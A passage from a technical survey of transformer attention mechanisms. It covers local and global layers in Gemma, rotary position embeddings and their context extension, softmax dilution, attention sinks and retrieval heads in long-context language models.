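| S-inhibition heads, from the final "to" to the second "John" | 4 | Any | 6 |
| Name mover heads, from the final "to" to "Mary" | 50,000 | Global | 11 |

The name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, which depend on the signal that "John" has appeared before. The circuit therefore needs two global layers in sequence. A different algorithm might need only one if, for example, heads in layer 5 could bring both names into the last clause and local heads could then choose between them.

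The same division applies to induction in general. A local layer can record which token came just before at any context length, because it only needs to attend one position back. But only a global layer can match the current token with an earlier occurrence if the token to copy is more than 1,023 positions back. In Gemma 3, the first global layer is layer 5, and any of the five local layers below it can record the preceding token.

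A short-prompt study can find a name mover head in any layer. If the head is in a local layer, it can't attend to "Mary" in the long prompt, however high it scored in the short one. It might still copy the name from a nearby token after a global head has moved the name there. It would then still be a name mover in a loose sense, but it would depend on a global head that researchers had no reason to look for when studying the short prompt.

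A head's layer number can rule out some claims about long prompts before anyone runs the model. The study of attention mean fields mentioned earlier found induction heads in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 of Gemma 2 2B. Local and global layers alternate in Gemma 2, so two of those four layers are local, whichever kind comes first. Induction heads in those two layers can copy from the latest 4,096 tokens, but at the end of a full 8K context they can't copy directly from the first half.

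### Where the copying heads are in Gemma 3 and 4

Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the internals of open models, hosts data on more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced the collection, which uses Luger and colleagues' tool, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. For each model, the site lists eight top-ranked heads.

| Model | Global share of layers | Top heads in global layers | Top heads in local layers |
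|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 of 48 | 8, in layers 5, 11, 17, 29 and 47 | None |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 of 62 | 7, in layers 5, 11, 17, 23, 35 and 59 | 1, in layer 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 of 60 | 5, in layers 5, 23, 41 and 59 | 3, in layers 3 and 28 |

Twenty of the 24 heads are in global layers, compared with about four if the heads were scattered at random. The row for Gemma 3 12B is for the instruction-tuned version. Neuronpedia's list for the base model has the same five layers, so the concentration was probably there before instruction tuning.

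Users can rank heads by induction score, attention to the previous token, attention entropy (how widely a head spreads its attention) or attention to the current token, but not by distance. The site also charts the distances over which each head attends, but Anthropic's *headvis*, the code behind the tool, computes that chart separately from the ranking metrics. The lists above are probably ordered by induction score, the first option and the one Lin and Chanin use in their demonstration. If they were ordered by entropy, global heads could rank highest simply because they have more tokens to spread their attention over.

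Luger and colleagues define a head's induction score as its average attention on pairs of tokens where literal copying would be correct. They compute it on ordinary text, whereas Olsson and colleagues used repeated random sequences. If the lists use this score, they suggest that Gemma 3's strongest literal copying heads are mostly in global layers.

How much of this concentration can be attributed to training depends on the length of the texts. Lin and Chanin name the dataset, a public collection called pile-uncopyrighted, but not the sequence length. If the sequences had at most 1,024 tokens, the window had no effect on the scores, and the concentration would show that global heads learned to do most of the copying during training. With longer sequences, the window itself would cause part of the concentration, because a local head has zero attention on any match outside its window, which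 lowers its average score.

All three models have at least one top-ranked head in layer 5, the earliest layer that can make a long-distance match. We would expect this if the models build their record of preceding tokens in the first few local layers and use it at the first opportunity. The evidence is only suggestive, because a head can score well on nearby repetitions without making a long-distance match, and Gemma 4 31B has two top-ranked heads in layer 3, before any global layer.

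The induction score also misses looser kinds of copying, because it counts only exact matches. Luger and colleagues found heads that match words by rhyme, by meaning or across languages. They note that researchers have paid less attention to heads that often attend over long distances. The distance charts would be a good place to start looking for such heads in Gemma, if the underlying sequences are much longer than the window.

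### Direct measurements of attention to a distant sentence

In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention goes to a distant fact in different layers. They trained models with 8 billion parameters in which layers with rotary position encoding (RoPE) alternated with layers that had no position encoding (NoPE). At first, all layers had full attention. The researchers hid a relevant sentence, the "needle", about halfway through a long text and asked a question about it. Then they separately added up the attention from the question and answer to the needle, to the first ten tokens, to the question and answer themselves, and to the rest of the text.

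At 32,000 tokens, the layers without position encoding gave the needle clearly more attention than the RoPE layers, which gave it almost none and favoured recent text. Every layer could attend to the needle, so the mask did not cause this difference, which developed during training.

The researchers then fine-tuned a version whose RoPE layers had a window of 8,192 tokens, much like the local layers of Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. On a needle test at 128,000 tokens, which is normally scored out of 10, the results were:

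| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 7.40 |
| Alternating layers, all with full attention | 8.04 |
| Alternating layers, RoPE layers limited to 8,192 tokens | 9.56 |

Limiting half of the layers to nearby text improved retrieval, which suggests that attention to distant text in the RoPE layers had been interfering with it. As further evidence, when the researchers changed a RoPE setting so that those layers attended further back, the other layers' share of attention on the needle fell from 0.0765 to 0.0369, and the score fell from 8.04 to 6.20.

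These measurements apply most directly to Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, whose global layers also lack position encoding. Gemma 3 uses RoPE in both local and global layers, though with different settings. The figures are also averaged over all heads in each type of layer, so a single RoPE head that attended strongly to the needle would barely change them. Attention alone also doesn't show that a head affected the answer. Testing that would require ablating or patching the same models layer by layer.

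### Short windows and long-range recall

The window may affect where a model learns to retrieve information, even in prompts shorter than the window. The most detailed evidence comes from *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, the previously mentioned study of models that combine sliding-window and recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at every token. The models had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens, with windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

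Averaged over several needle tests and text lengths, the model with the smallest window scored 16 percentage points higher than the model with the largest, about 34% compared with 18%. On the simpler needle tests at 131,000 tokens, the models with shorter windows found the needle about 30% of the time, and the model with the 2,048-token window almost never did. Yet that model had the best perplexity, 2.523 compared with 2.551 for the model with the smallest window. Gemma 3's perplexity ablations could therefore have missed a similar difference in recall.

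Most useful information in training texts lies within 2,048 tokens, which fits the paper's explanation that a large window leaves the recurrent layers undertrained. This explanation is also supported by an experiment in which the window switched at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens for most of training. The resulting model recalled distant text about as well as the short-window model, even with a window of 2,048 tokens at test time.

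The paper repeated the comparison with full-attention layers in place of the recurrent ones, a design much closer to Gemma's. Larger windows again reduced accuracy on needle tests, at lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. This is direct evidence that the result extends to local-global stacks, but only for small models and lengths up to that of their training sequences. The models also had one local layer per global layer, not five. We might expect a smaller effect with full-attention layers than with recurrent ones, because a full-attention layer can look up an exact earlier token, which makes it a better alternative to the window than a recurrent layer's fixed-size summary.

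The advantage of short windows may also be limited to needle tests. On BABILong, which tests reasoning about facts scattered through long texts, the recurrent hybrid with the 2,048-token window scored 7.29, compared with 4.68 for the 128-token window. All the models did poorly, so this difference is weaker evidence than the needle results.

Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, found that the best window size depends on whether the model is trained further on longer sequences. Their models had between 376 million and 1 billion parameters and used no position encoding in their full-attention layers. After training on 4,000-token sequences, models with short windows did better on longer texts. After further training on 32,000-token sequences, a wider window gave better results. They attribute this to a "short-context learning trap", in which further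 training fails to improve long-context performance as expected.

Gemma 3 falls between these cases. Google DeepMind pre-trained it on 32,000-token sequences and extended the larger models to 128,000 tokens near the end, with the window fixed at 1,024 tokens. Neither study can show whether a different window size would have improved its recall.

If short windows push retrieval into global layers, Gemma 3's long-range heads should be easier to locate than Gemma 2's, because Gemma 2's window was four times as large. The few heads discussed above fit this prediction: 15 of 16 are in global layers in Gemma 3, and two of four in Gemma 2. But the methods differed, and the two Gemma generations differ in much more than the window. The 1.4-billion-parameter local-global models would be a better test, because researchers could compare where induction heads appear in models whose training differed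 only in the window.

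## Rotary position embeddings and their extension to long contexts

A layer's mask determines which tokens a head can attend to, and the attention scores determine how much it attends to each. The formula for these scores doesn't include token order. GPT-2 encodes the order by adding a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions to the token embeddings. Most layers in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which uses rotations to make each score depend on the distance between tokens. Designers have since slowed many of these rotations so that models work on longer texts, and some newer models omit part of RoPE. A study on short prompts can detect only some of these changes.

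### Turning distance into an angle

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, wanted the score between a query and a key to depend on their content and the distance between them, but not on where in the text they are. If queries and keys were vectors in a plane, rotating the query at position $i$ by the angle $i\theta$ and the key at position $j$ by $j\theta$ would achieve this. The rotations keep the vectors' lengths the same and change the angle between them by $(i-j)\theta$. Since the dot product depends only on those lengths and that angle, position affects the score only through the distance $i-j$.

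A real head has $d$ coordinates. RoPE divides them into $d/2$ pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. With the pairs numbered from $c = 0$, pair $c$ turns by

$$\theta_c = b^{-2c/d}$$

radians per token, where $b$ is a fixed number called the base. Su and colleagues used 10,000. The score, before the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, is then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{c=0}^{d/2-1} \lVert q^{(c)}\rVert\,\lVert k^{(c)}\rVert \cos\big(\varphi_c + (i-j)\,\theta_c\big),$$

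where $\varphi_c$ is the angle between the two arrows in pair $c$ before any rotation. Pair 0 turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token, and each later pair is slower. The wavelength of a pair is the number of tokens it needs for a full turn:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_c} = 2\pi\, b^{2c/d}.$$

In the mango sentence, the final "to" comes 12 tokens after "Mary". Pair 0 makes almost two full turns over that distance, while the slowest pair in a head with $d = 128$ and $b = 10{,}000$ turns by less than a tenth of a degree.

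RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so it affects which tokens a head attends to but not what it copies from them. Unrelated text placed before the whole mango sentence leaves "Mary" 12 tokens before "to" and doesn't change any of the angles between them, so this design, suggested earlier as a compromise between short and long prompts, tests competition from other tokens but not distance. Filler between the two clauses changes every angle between "to" and "Mary".

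Su and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the score that shrinks as distance grows, which they considered desirable because distant words are usually less related. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, dispute that this decay explains why RoPE works. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at that distance. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay. The model therefore has to learn to give a distant token low weight, because RoPE alone doesn't impose it.

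### Slowing the rotations

Suppose a model is trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. During training, a pair with a wavelength of 100,000 tokens never turns by more than 30 degrees. At a distance of 50,000 tokens it would turn by 180 degrees, an angle the model has not been trained on for that pair. Fast pairs don't have this problem, because they pass through every angle many times during training. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, add that a pair which never completes a turn gives every token a unique angle relative to the first one, so the model can also use that pair to estimate roughly where a token is in the text.

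Designers can avoid most of the unfamiliar angles by raising the base. Raising it from $b$ to $b'$ slows pair $c$ by a factor of $(b'/b)^{2c/d}$. If the base rises from 10,000 to 1 million, pair 0 keeps its speed, the middle pair rotates ten times slower and the last pair nearly a hundred times slower. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000. Gemma 3 uses 1 million in its global layers and keeps 10,000 in its local layers, which never attend further back than 1,023 tokens. Peng and colleagues point out that the best base for a given length usually has to be found by trial and error.

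Position interpolation is a simpler method that divides every position by $s$, the ratio of the new context length to the old one. With $s = 8$, position 80,000 gets the angles that position 10,000 had before. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) used it to extend the first LLaMA models to 32,768 tokens with at most 1,000 steps of further training. The drawback is that the fast pairs slow down by the same factor as the slow ones. With $s = 8$, pair 0 turns by 7 degrees per token instead of 57, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier models extended this way began to degrade beyond a factor of about 8, even after further training.

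YaRN treats the pairs differently. For each pair, Peng and colleagues compute $r = L/\lambda_c$, the number of turns it makes within the original length $L$, and replace its speed with

$$\theta_c' = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\theta_c}{s} + \gamma\,\theta_c, \qquad \gamma = \frac{r-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha},$$

setting $\gamma$ to 0 below $\alpha$ and to 1 above $\beta$. For Llama models they recommend $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 32$. Pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed, pairs that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor $s$, and those in between get a mixture. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by $(0.1\ln s + 1)^2$, which is 1.46 for $s = 8$, so that attention becomes more concentrated. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and 13B for 400 steps with $s = 16$ and another 200 with $s = 32$. The resulting models worked at 128K tokens although the training segments had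 only 64K.

### Llama 3.1 8B, pair by pair

Llama 3.1 uses the same formula as YaRN with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, and without the change to the attention scores. Its original length is 8,192 and its factor is 8. In the 8B model each query and key has 128 coordinates, which makes 64 pairs, so

$$\lambda_c = 2\pi \times 500{,}000^{\,c/64},$$

and each pair's wavelength is 1.23 times that of the pair before it.

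A pair keeps its speed if it makes more than four turns in 8,192 tokens, which means a wavelength under 2,048. Solving for $c$ gives

$$c < \frac{64\,\ln(2{,}048/2\pi)}{\ln 500{,}000} = 28.2,$$

so pairs 0 to 28 are unchanged, 29 in total. A pair slows eightfold if its wavelength is over 8,192, and the same calculation gives $c > 34.98$, or the 29 pairs from 35 to 63. The six pairs from 29 to 34 get a mixture and slow down by factors between 1.2 and 5.3. With YaRN's recommended $\beta = 32$, only 19 pairs would have kept their speed and 16 would have been mixtures.

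| Pair | Wavelength before | Wavelength after | Rotation over 50 tokens, before and after | Rotation over 50,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.0 turns, same | 7,958 turns, same |
| 28 | 1,957 | 1,957 | 9.2°, same | 25.6 turns, same |
| 32 | 4,443 | 11,972 | 4.1°, 1.5° | 11.3 turns, 4.2 turns |
| 45 | 63,900 | 511,000 | 0.28°, 0.04° | 282°, 35° |
| 63 | 2.6 million | 20.5 million | 0.007°, 0.001° | 7.0°, 0.9° |

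Slowing the rotation by a factor of 8 stretches 8,192 tokens to 65,536, half the model's limit of 131,072. At the full limit, the slowest pairs still turn twice as far as they would over 8,192 tokens at their original speed. The rule alone therefore can't have been enough, and Llama 3.1 was also trained further on long texts.

### What heads do with fast and slow pairs

Barbero and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, a 2024 model with full attention and a RoPE base of 10,000. Using ten quotations from Shakespeare, they measured the average length of the query and key vectors in each of a head's 128 coordinate pairs. A pair with short vectors can't contribute much to the attention score, whatever the angle between them. In every layer, the slowly rotating pairs had much longer vectors than the others. The corresponding coordinates of the value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern,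 so rotation probably causes the difference.

The few heads that used the fastest pairs heavily attended by position alone. One head in the first layer attended from each token to itself, and another attended to the preceding token. Barbero and colleagues show how a previous-token head can work. All keys point the same way, and the query is turned back from that direction by one token's worth of rotation. Only the key one position back then lines up with the query. The fastest pairs are best for this because an error of one token already puts the query and key 57 degrees out of line. Gemma 7B seems to have learned nearly this solution. In the head that attends to the current token, one token's score with itself was 383 out of a possible 484, while its score with the preceding token was 82.

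They suspect that the slow pairs carry content, because a match in them gives about the same attention score at any moderate distance. One head shows both uses. It attends to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, which requires fast pairs. Otherwise it attends to the start of the text, apparently through a band of slow pairs.

Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Its pairs with large norms begin at around pair 40, well inside the group whose rotation Meta's rule slows eightfold. In the last layer, Barbero and colleagues also found a head that uses its fast pairs to attend to the current token. The other three heads in its group use those pairs much less. All four heads share the same keys, so the difference must lie in their queries.

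If fast pairs handle position and slow pairs handle content, Llama 3.1's rule looks well designed, because it doesn't change the pairs used for precise positional attention and it keeps content matches aligned over longer distances. The measurements only partly support this. An arrow's length limits a pair's influence but doesn't measure it, and tests on short quotations can't show how a content match holds up 50,000 tokens away. Barbero and colleagues also note that the medium-speed pairs' arrows are short but not zero-length, so these pairs may still matter.

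*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* raises a related concern about heads that retrieve from far back.

 If fast pairs are unreliable over long distances, such heads may leave many of their coordinates almost unused, as that 2025 paper proposes.

### When fast rotations come round again

Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that a head attending to the preceding token is unaffected by context length, even though that token is always one position away.

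*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) classifies heads by where they attend after the input tokens change places. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a symbolic head follows the tokens to their new positions. The researchers trained 12-layer RoPE models with one head per layer on two puzzles. In the number puzzle, each number is how many steps to jump back, and the answer is the letter reached after up to four jumps. In the letter puzzle, the second letter of a pair matches the first letter of the earlier pair to jump to. The number puzzle required both kinds of head, while the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones.

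They then lengthened the inputs by adding symbols before the part that contains the answer, which leaves the jumps unchanged. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times its training length. The number model barely worked beyond its training length.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a head finds a position with a single rotating pair. The text's $n$ positions are then points on a circle, and at least two of them must lie within $2\pi/n$ of each other. The right position can therefore outscore the next-best position by at most about $2\pi^2/n^2$, where a perfect match scores 1. This limit is 0.10 for 14 tokens and 0.002 for 100. For a symbolic head with a slow pair and an eight-letter alphabet, the limit is 0.27 for 14 tokens and 0.13 for 100. The theory underestimates the trained letter model, since the symbolic head's limit reaches zero at about 290 tokens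 at the rotation speed in Urrutia and colleagues' illustration. The model presumably combined several pairs or used slower ones.

The same ordering appeared in GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested with reasoning switched off and only one jump. At 100 tokens, accuracy was below 10% on the number puzzle and above 65% on the letter puzzle. But this is weak evidence about RoPE, because the companies haven't published how these models encode position, and counting back through a list may be hard for other reasons.

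In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention of a first-layer head in Qwen3-8B, a large open model, over 100 book excerpts of 4,096 tokens. The head attends mainly to the preceding token, but much of its attention also goes to tokens at certain greater distances, where its active dimension pairs have rotated to almost the same angles as for the preceding token. Such matches are common because only 7 of the head's 64 pairs are substantially active. A longer text contains more of these distances, and the tokens at each one take some of the attention.

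WavePrune removes the coincidences by ignoring a pair's contribution beyond its first full turn. Du and colleagues applied it without any training to five models and measured the average score on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, at 64K and 128K tokens.

| Model | Ordinary RoPE | One turn per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.2 | 38.7 |
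| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 35.2 |

Only the gain for Qwen3-8B is large, but surprisingly, four models did no worse without most of their fast pairs' contributions at long range. Llama 3.1 8B did worse, so its heads may depend on later turns in some way. Researchers shouldn't assume that those turns are noise in a model they haven't tested.

Du and colleagues also trained small models on 2,048 tokens and tested them on 4,096. On a number sequence in which each term depends on the previous four, ordinary heads kept 76.7% of their attention to nearby tokens at the longer length, compared with 82.8% for heads with WavePrune. On a task of recalling a number from earlier text, some ordinary retrieval heads attended to the number in some samples and gave it almost no attention in others, while retrieval heads with WavePrune were much more consistent. The fast pairs can therefore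 disturb content matching as well as positional attention.

A previous-token head found in short-prompt studies may keep its function in a long text but become weaker. In a fourteen-token sentence, only four of Llama 3.1 8B's 64 dimension pairs complete a full rotation, so the rotations are unlikely to line up by chance.

### Partial rotation, and global layers with none

Even a slow rotation will bring a matching query and key out of alignment if the text is long enough. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't attend reliably to a particular token once the text is long enough. They propose not rotating the slowest pairs. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the score then splits into a sum over the rotating pairs, which depends on distance, and an ordinary dot product over the rest, which doesn't.

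To test the idea, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on 8,192-token sequences and compared perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |

Leaving a quarter of the pairs unrotated helped slightly on one dataset and made no real difference on the other. Leaving three quarters unrotated was worse than ordinary RoPE on both.

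Gemma 4 nevertheless leaves three quarters of the pairs in each key unrotated in its global layers. In the 31B model, 64 of the 256 pairs rotate, according to Bainsla. Grootendorst, a Google DeepMind employee who wrote a guide to the models, explains that small rotations add up over the distances that global layers cover and can misalign tokens that should match. This design doesn't contradict Barbero and colleagues' test, which used the same rotation in every layer and far shorter texts. Most of Gemma 4's layers are local and can supply precise positions.

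If Gemma 4 keeps Gemma 3's base of 1 million, the slowest rotating pair in these layers has a wavelength of 188 tokens, so every rotating pair completes a turn within a 200-token prompt. The other 192 pairs don't rotate, so they contribute the same amount to the score for "Mary" whether it is 12 tokens away or 50,000. Short prompts would therefore be more informative about how position affects these layers than they are for Llama 3.1, where the slow pairs keep rotating throughout the text.

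Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer don't use RoPE in their global layers. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single head without position encoding, taken in isolation, can't reliably attend to the preceding token, because two copies of the same word have the same key and get the same weight. In these models, however, earlier local layers with RoPE can write different information at the two copies, which lets a global head distinguish them. A global head that seems to attend by position must be using information from earlier layers or the effect of the causal mask. Patching only that head would not show where the information came from.

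Meta's code for Llama 4 also multiplies the queries in the global layers by a factor that stays at 1 for roughly the first 8,000 positions, so experiments on shorter prompts cannot show its effect. The factor then grows slowly, reaching about 1.26 at position 100,000.

### What a short prompt picks up

A model that uses the same slowed rotations at every length also applies them to a fourteen-token prompt, but how much they matter there depends on the method. Llama 3.1's rule changes no pair's angle by more than 2.6 degrees over 50 tokens, so it has almost no direct effect on a short prompt. Google DeepMind extended Gemma 3's global layers with a method similar to position interpolation and a factor of 8, which greatly changes the angles even between neighbouring tokens. This could make it hard for a global head in Gemma 3 to single out the preceding token, and previous-token heads may be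 easier to find in local layers.

YaRN's change to the attention scores also affects short prompts. If a head gives one of 14 tokens a weight of 0.59 and divides the rest equally among the others, multiplying its scores by 1.46 raises that weight to 0.85, even without further training. A study that compared such a head before and after extension could mistake the effect of the multiplication for a change in the head's role.

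Some software adjusts the factor to the length of the text. Peng and colleagues call this dynamic scaling, with $s = \max(1, n/L)$ for a text of $n$ tokens. The rotations slow down only when the text exceeds the original limit $L$, so the extension does not affect short prompts. Peng and colleagues recommend this method partly because a fixed factor can reduce performance on texts shorter than $L$.

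A model processing a short prompt uses the changed frequencies of the slow rotations, but the prompt is too short to show what the change was for. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11 of the 64 pairs complete a turn within 50 tokens, and 39 do within 131,072. If a query and a key match perfectly in pair 45, one of the slow pairs, the match keeps practically all of its score at 50 tokens with or without the extension. At 50,000 tokens, it keeps 82% with the extension and 20% without.

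RoPE makes this easy to study, because its angles depend on the position numbers that the software assigns. A researcher could run the fourteen-token mango sentence but add 50,000 to the position of every token from the second "John" onwards. The final "to" would then be 50,012 positions from "Mary" with no filler in between. If the name mover heads stopped working, the cause would be rotation rather than competition from other tokens. Such gaps don't occur in training, so a failure would need a second check with real text, but success would be evidence that the heads tolerate rotation at that distance.

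Activation patching also has to account for rotation, because software usually stores keys after rotating them. If a researcher copies the stored key for "Mary" from position 2 of one prompt to position 40,000 of another, the heads will compute attention scores as if it were 39,998 tokens further away than it is. The researcher can avoid this by copying the key before rotation and rotating it for its new position.

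### Comparing models before and after extension

The ideal evidence would come from tracing the same circuit in one model before and after extension. Barbero and colleagues provide less direct evidence by finding that Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B use fast and slow pairs in similar ways. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on a particular base or context limit. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what extension did to any head. Their experiment with a base of 500,000 is better controlled, but they report only perplexity for it.

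Yang and colleagues measured attention in models that alternate layers with and without rotations. Changing the rotations in some layers also changed what heads did in the layers without them. More reassuringly, studies of retrieval heads have found largely the same heads before and after context extension, though a head can keep its role while the heads that supply its input change.

None of these results separates the effect of the new frequencies from that of the further training that usually comes with them. Peng and colleagues' extended Llama 2 7B would suit a test of this, because it started from the ordinary model's weights and had only a few hundred steps of further training. A researcher could run the old and new weights with both the old and new rotations, and patch the same heads in each of the four combinations at 20, 2,000 and 50,000 tokens. If a head's effect changed only with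 the weights, the further training would be responsible, and a study of the original model would be a poor guide to the extended one even on short prompts. If it changed only with the rotations and only at 50,000 tokens, the short-prompt finding would still hold for the extended model on short prompts.

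## Whether attention heads keep their roles at long context

Rotation changes the score for one pair of tokens, but the weight a head gives to a token also depends on its scores for all the others. A longer context divides the weight among more tokens, so a head may still score the right token highest but copy much less from it. A head keeps its role only if it still attends to the right tokens and its output still affects the answer.

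### Softmax dilution

Suppose a head scores one target token $g$ higher than each of the other $n-1$ tokens. The attention formula then gives the target a weight of

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}.$$

| Tokens the head can attend to | Target's weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 2.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.5 |

A sliding window limits this dilution because $n$ can't exceed $W$. In Gemma 3's local layers, a lead of 5 always gives a weight of at least 0.13, however long the text is. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem for the global layers.

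Training can produce larger leads, but only up to a limit. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that heads with full attention can't stay focused on a few tokens once the context is long enough, because a finite vocabulary limits how far apart the scores can be. The proof doesn't show whether 100,000 tokens is long enough for this to matter in any particular model.

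Real competitors also differ in strength. In a novel about Mary and John, other names compete with "Mary" far more than "the" does. If the target leads $k$ similar tokens by $u$ and $m$ unrelated tokens by $g$, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + k e^{-u} + m e^{-g}}.$$

With $u = 2$ and $g = 12$, the formula gives these weights:

| Other names in the text | 20 unrelated tokens | 100,000 unrelated tokens |
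|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 19 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

In this example, 19 other names reduce the weight more than 100,000 unrelated tokens do.

### Attention sinks

Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head with no useful match must still attend to something. In most models, it attends to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink's value vector is usually small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. One example is the Gemma 7B head that attends to a preceding apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues found that the start token had the smallest value vector in that head and the apostrophe had the largest.

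Attention sinks are common in the Llama 3.1 models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the 8B model give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, as do 73% of heads in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

A token becomes a sink mainly because of its position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied the extremely large activations that usually accompany sinks. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of the vocabulary produced them in first position, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks process it the same way in every prompt. After normalization, its keys are nearly constant, which lets many heads give it a reliably high score.

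Attention sinks complicate input attribution. In an attention map, the first token gets most of the weight, although the heads copy very little from it. Deleting that token can still make predictions much worse. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a special start token always in first position, and removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. The token carried no information about the text, but without it the heads had to attend to other tokens.

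A sink also takes weight from the target. If a head scores the sink 8 higher than ordinary tokens, the sink gets the same weight as 2,981 of them. A target that scores 10 higher than ordinary tokens then gets a weight of 0.88 among 20 tokens, 0.85 among 1,024 and 0.18 among 100,000. The first thousand tokens barely change the target's weight because the sink gets much more weight than all of them together.

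The same arithmetic applies to a head with no match. Its sink would get a weight of 0.99 among 20 tokens but only 0.03 among 100,000, so a head that is practically inactive in a short prompt could average over thousands of irrelevant tokens in a long one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports at least the direction of this effect. It reports that the share of heads with a sink tended to fall as inputs became longer, especially under strict definitions of a sink.

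### Training length and sinks

The context length used in training may affect how many attention sinks a model develops. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. The models trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts had many more.

In "Why do LLMs attend to the first token?", Barbero et al. argue that attention sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the states of different tokens too similar. In Gemma 7B, they replaced one word, such as "greatest" with "best", and tracked how the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start token. On this account, longer contexts and deeper models need more sinks because they mix more information.

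Sun and colleagues found a different pattern in models with 7 billion parameters. They varied which positions in a sequence counted towards the training loss.

| Positions that counted | Sink ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% |

The maximum length made little difference as long as early positions counted, but most of the sinks disappeared when they didn't. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to predict the next word.

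The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of length levels off after a few hundred tokens. If so, context extension may not change the number of sinks much, since it usually starts from a model with thousands of tokens of context. The models also differed in size and amount of training, and Sun and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised the ratio from 46% to 63%.

A gate can switch a head off without a sink. Sun and colleagues added one that can scale down each head's output depending on the current token, and the sink ratio fell to 6.4% without worsening perplexity. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe a similar result by Qiu and colleagues in a model with 15 billion parameters, where a gate cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated model also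 scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark at 128K tokens, against 31.7 without the gate. This suggests that models don't need sinks at long context, although they may well need some way to switch heads off.

### Retrieval heads

The best-known evidence for stable roles comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used needle tests in which the model could answer only by repeating the hidden sentence. For each token the model generated, they checked which input token had the largest weight in each head. A head counted as copying if that input token was part of the needle and matched the generated token. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, the head's retrieval score is

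$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues scored each head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9. They ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1.

Only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token. In a version of Llama 2 7B extended to 80,000 tokens, 12 heads copied at least part of the needle in every context.

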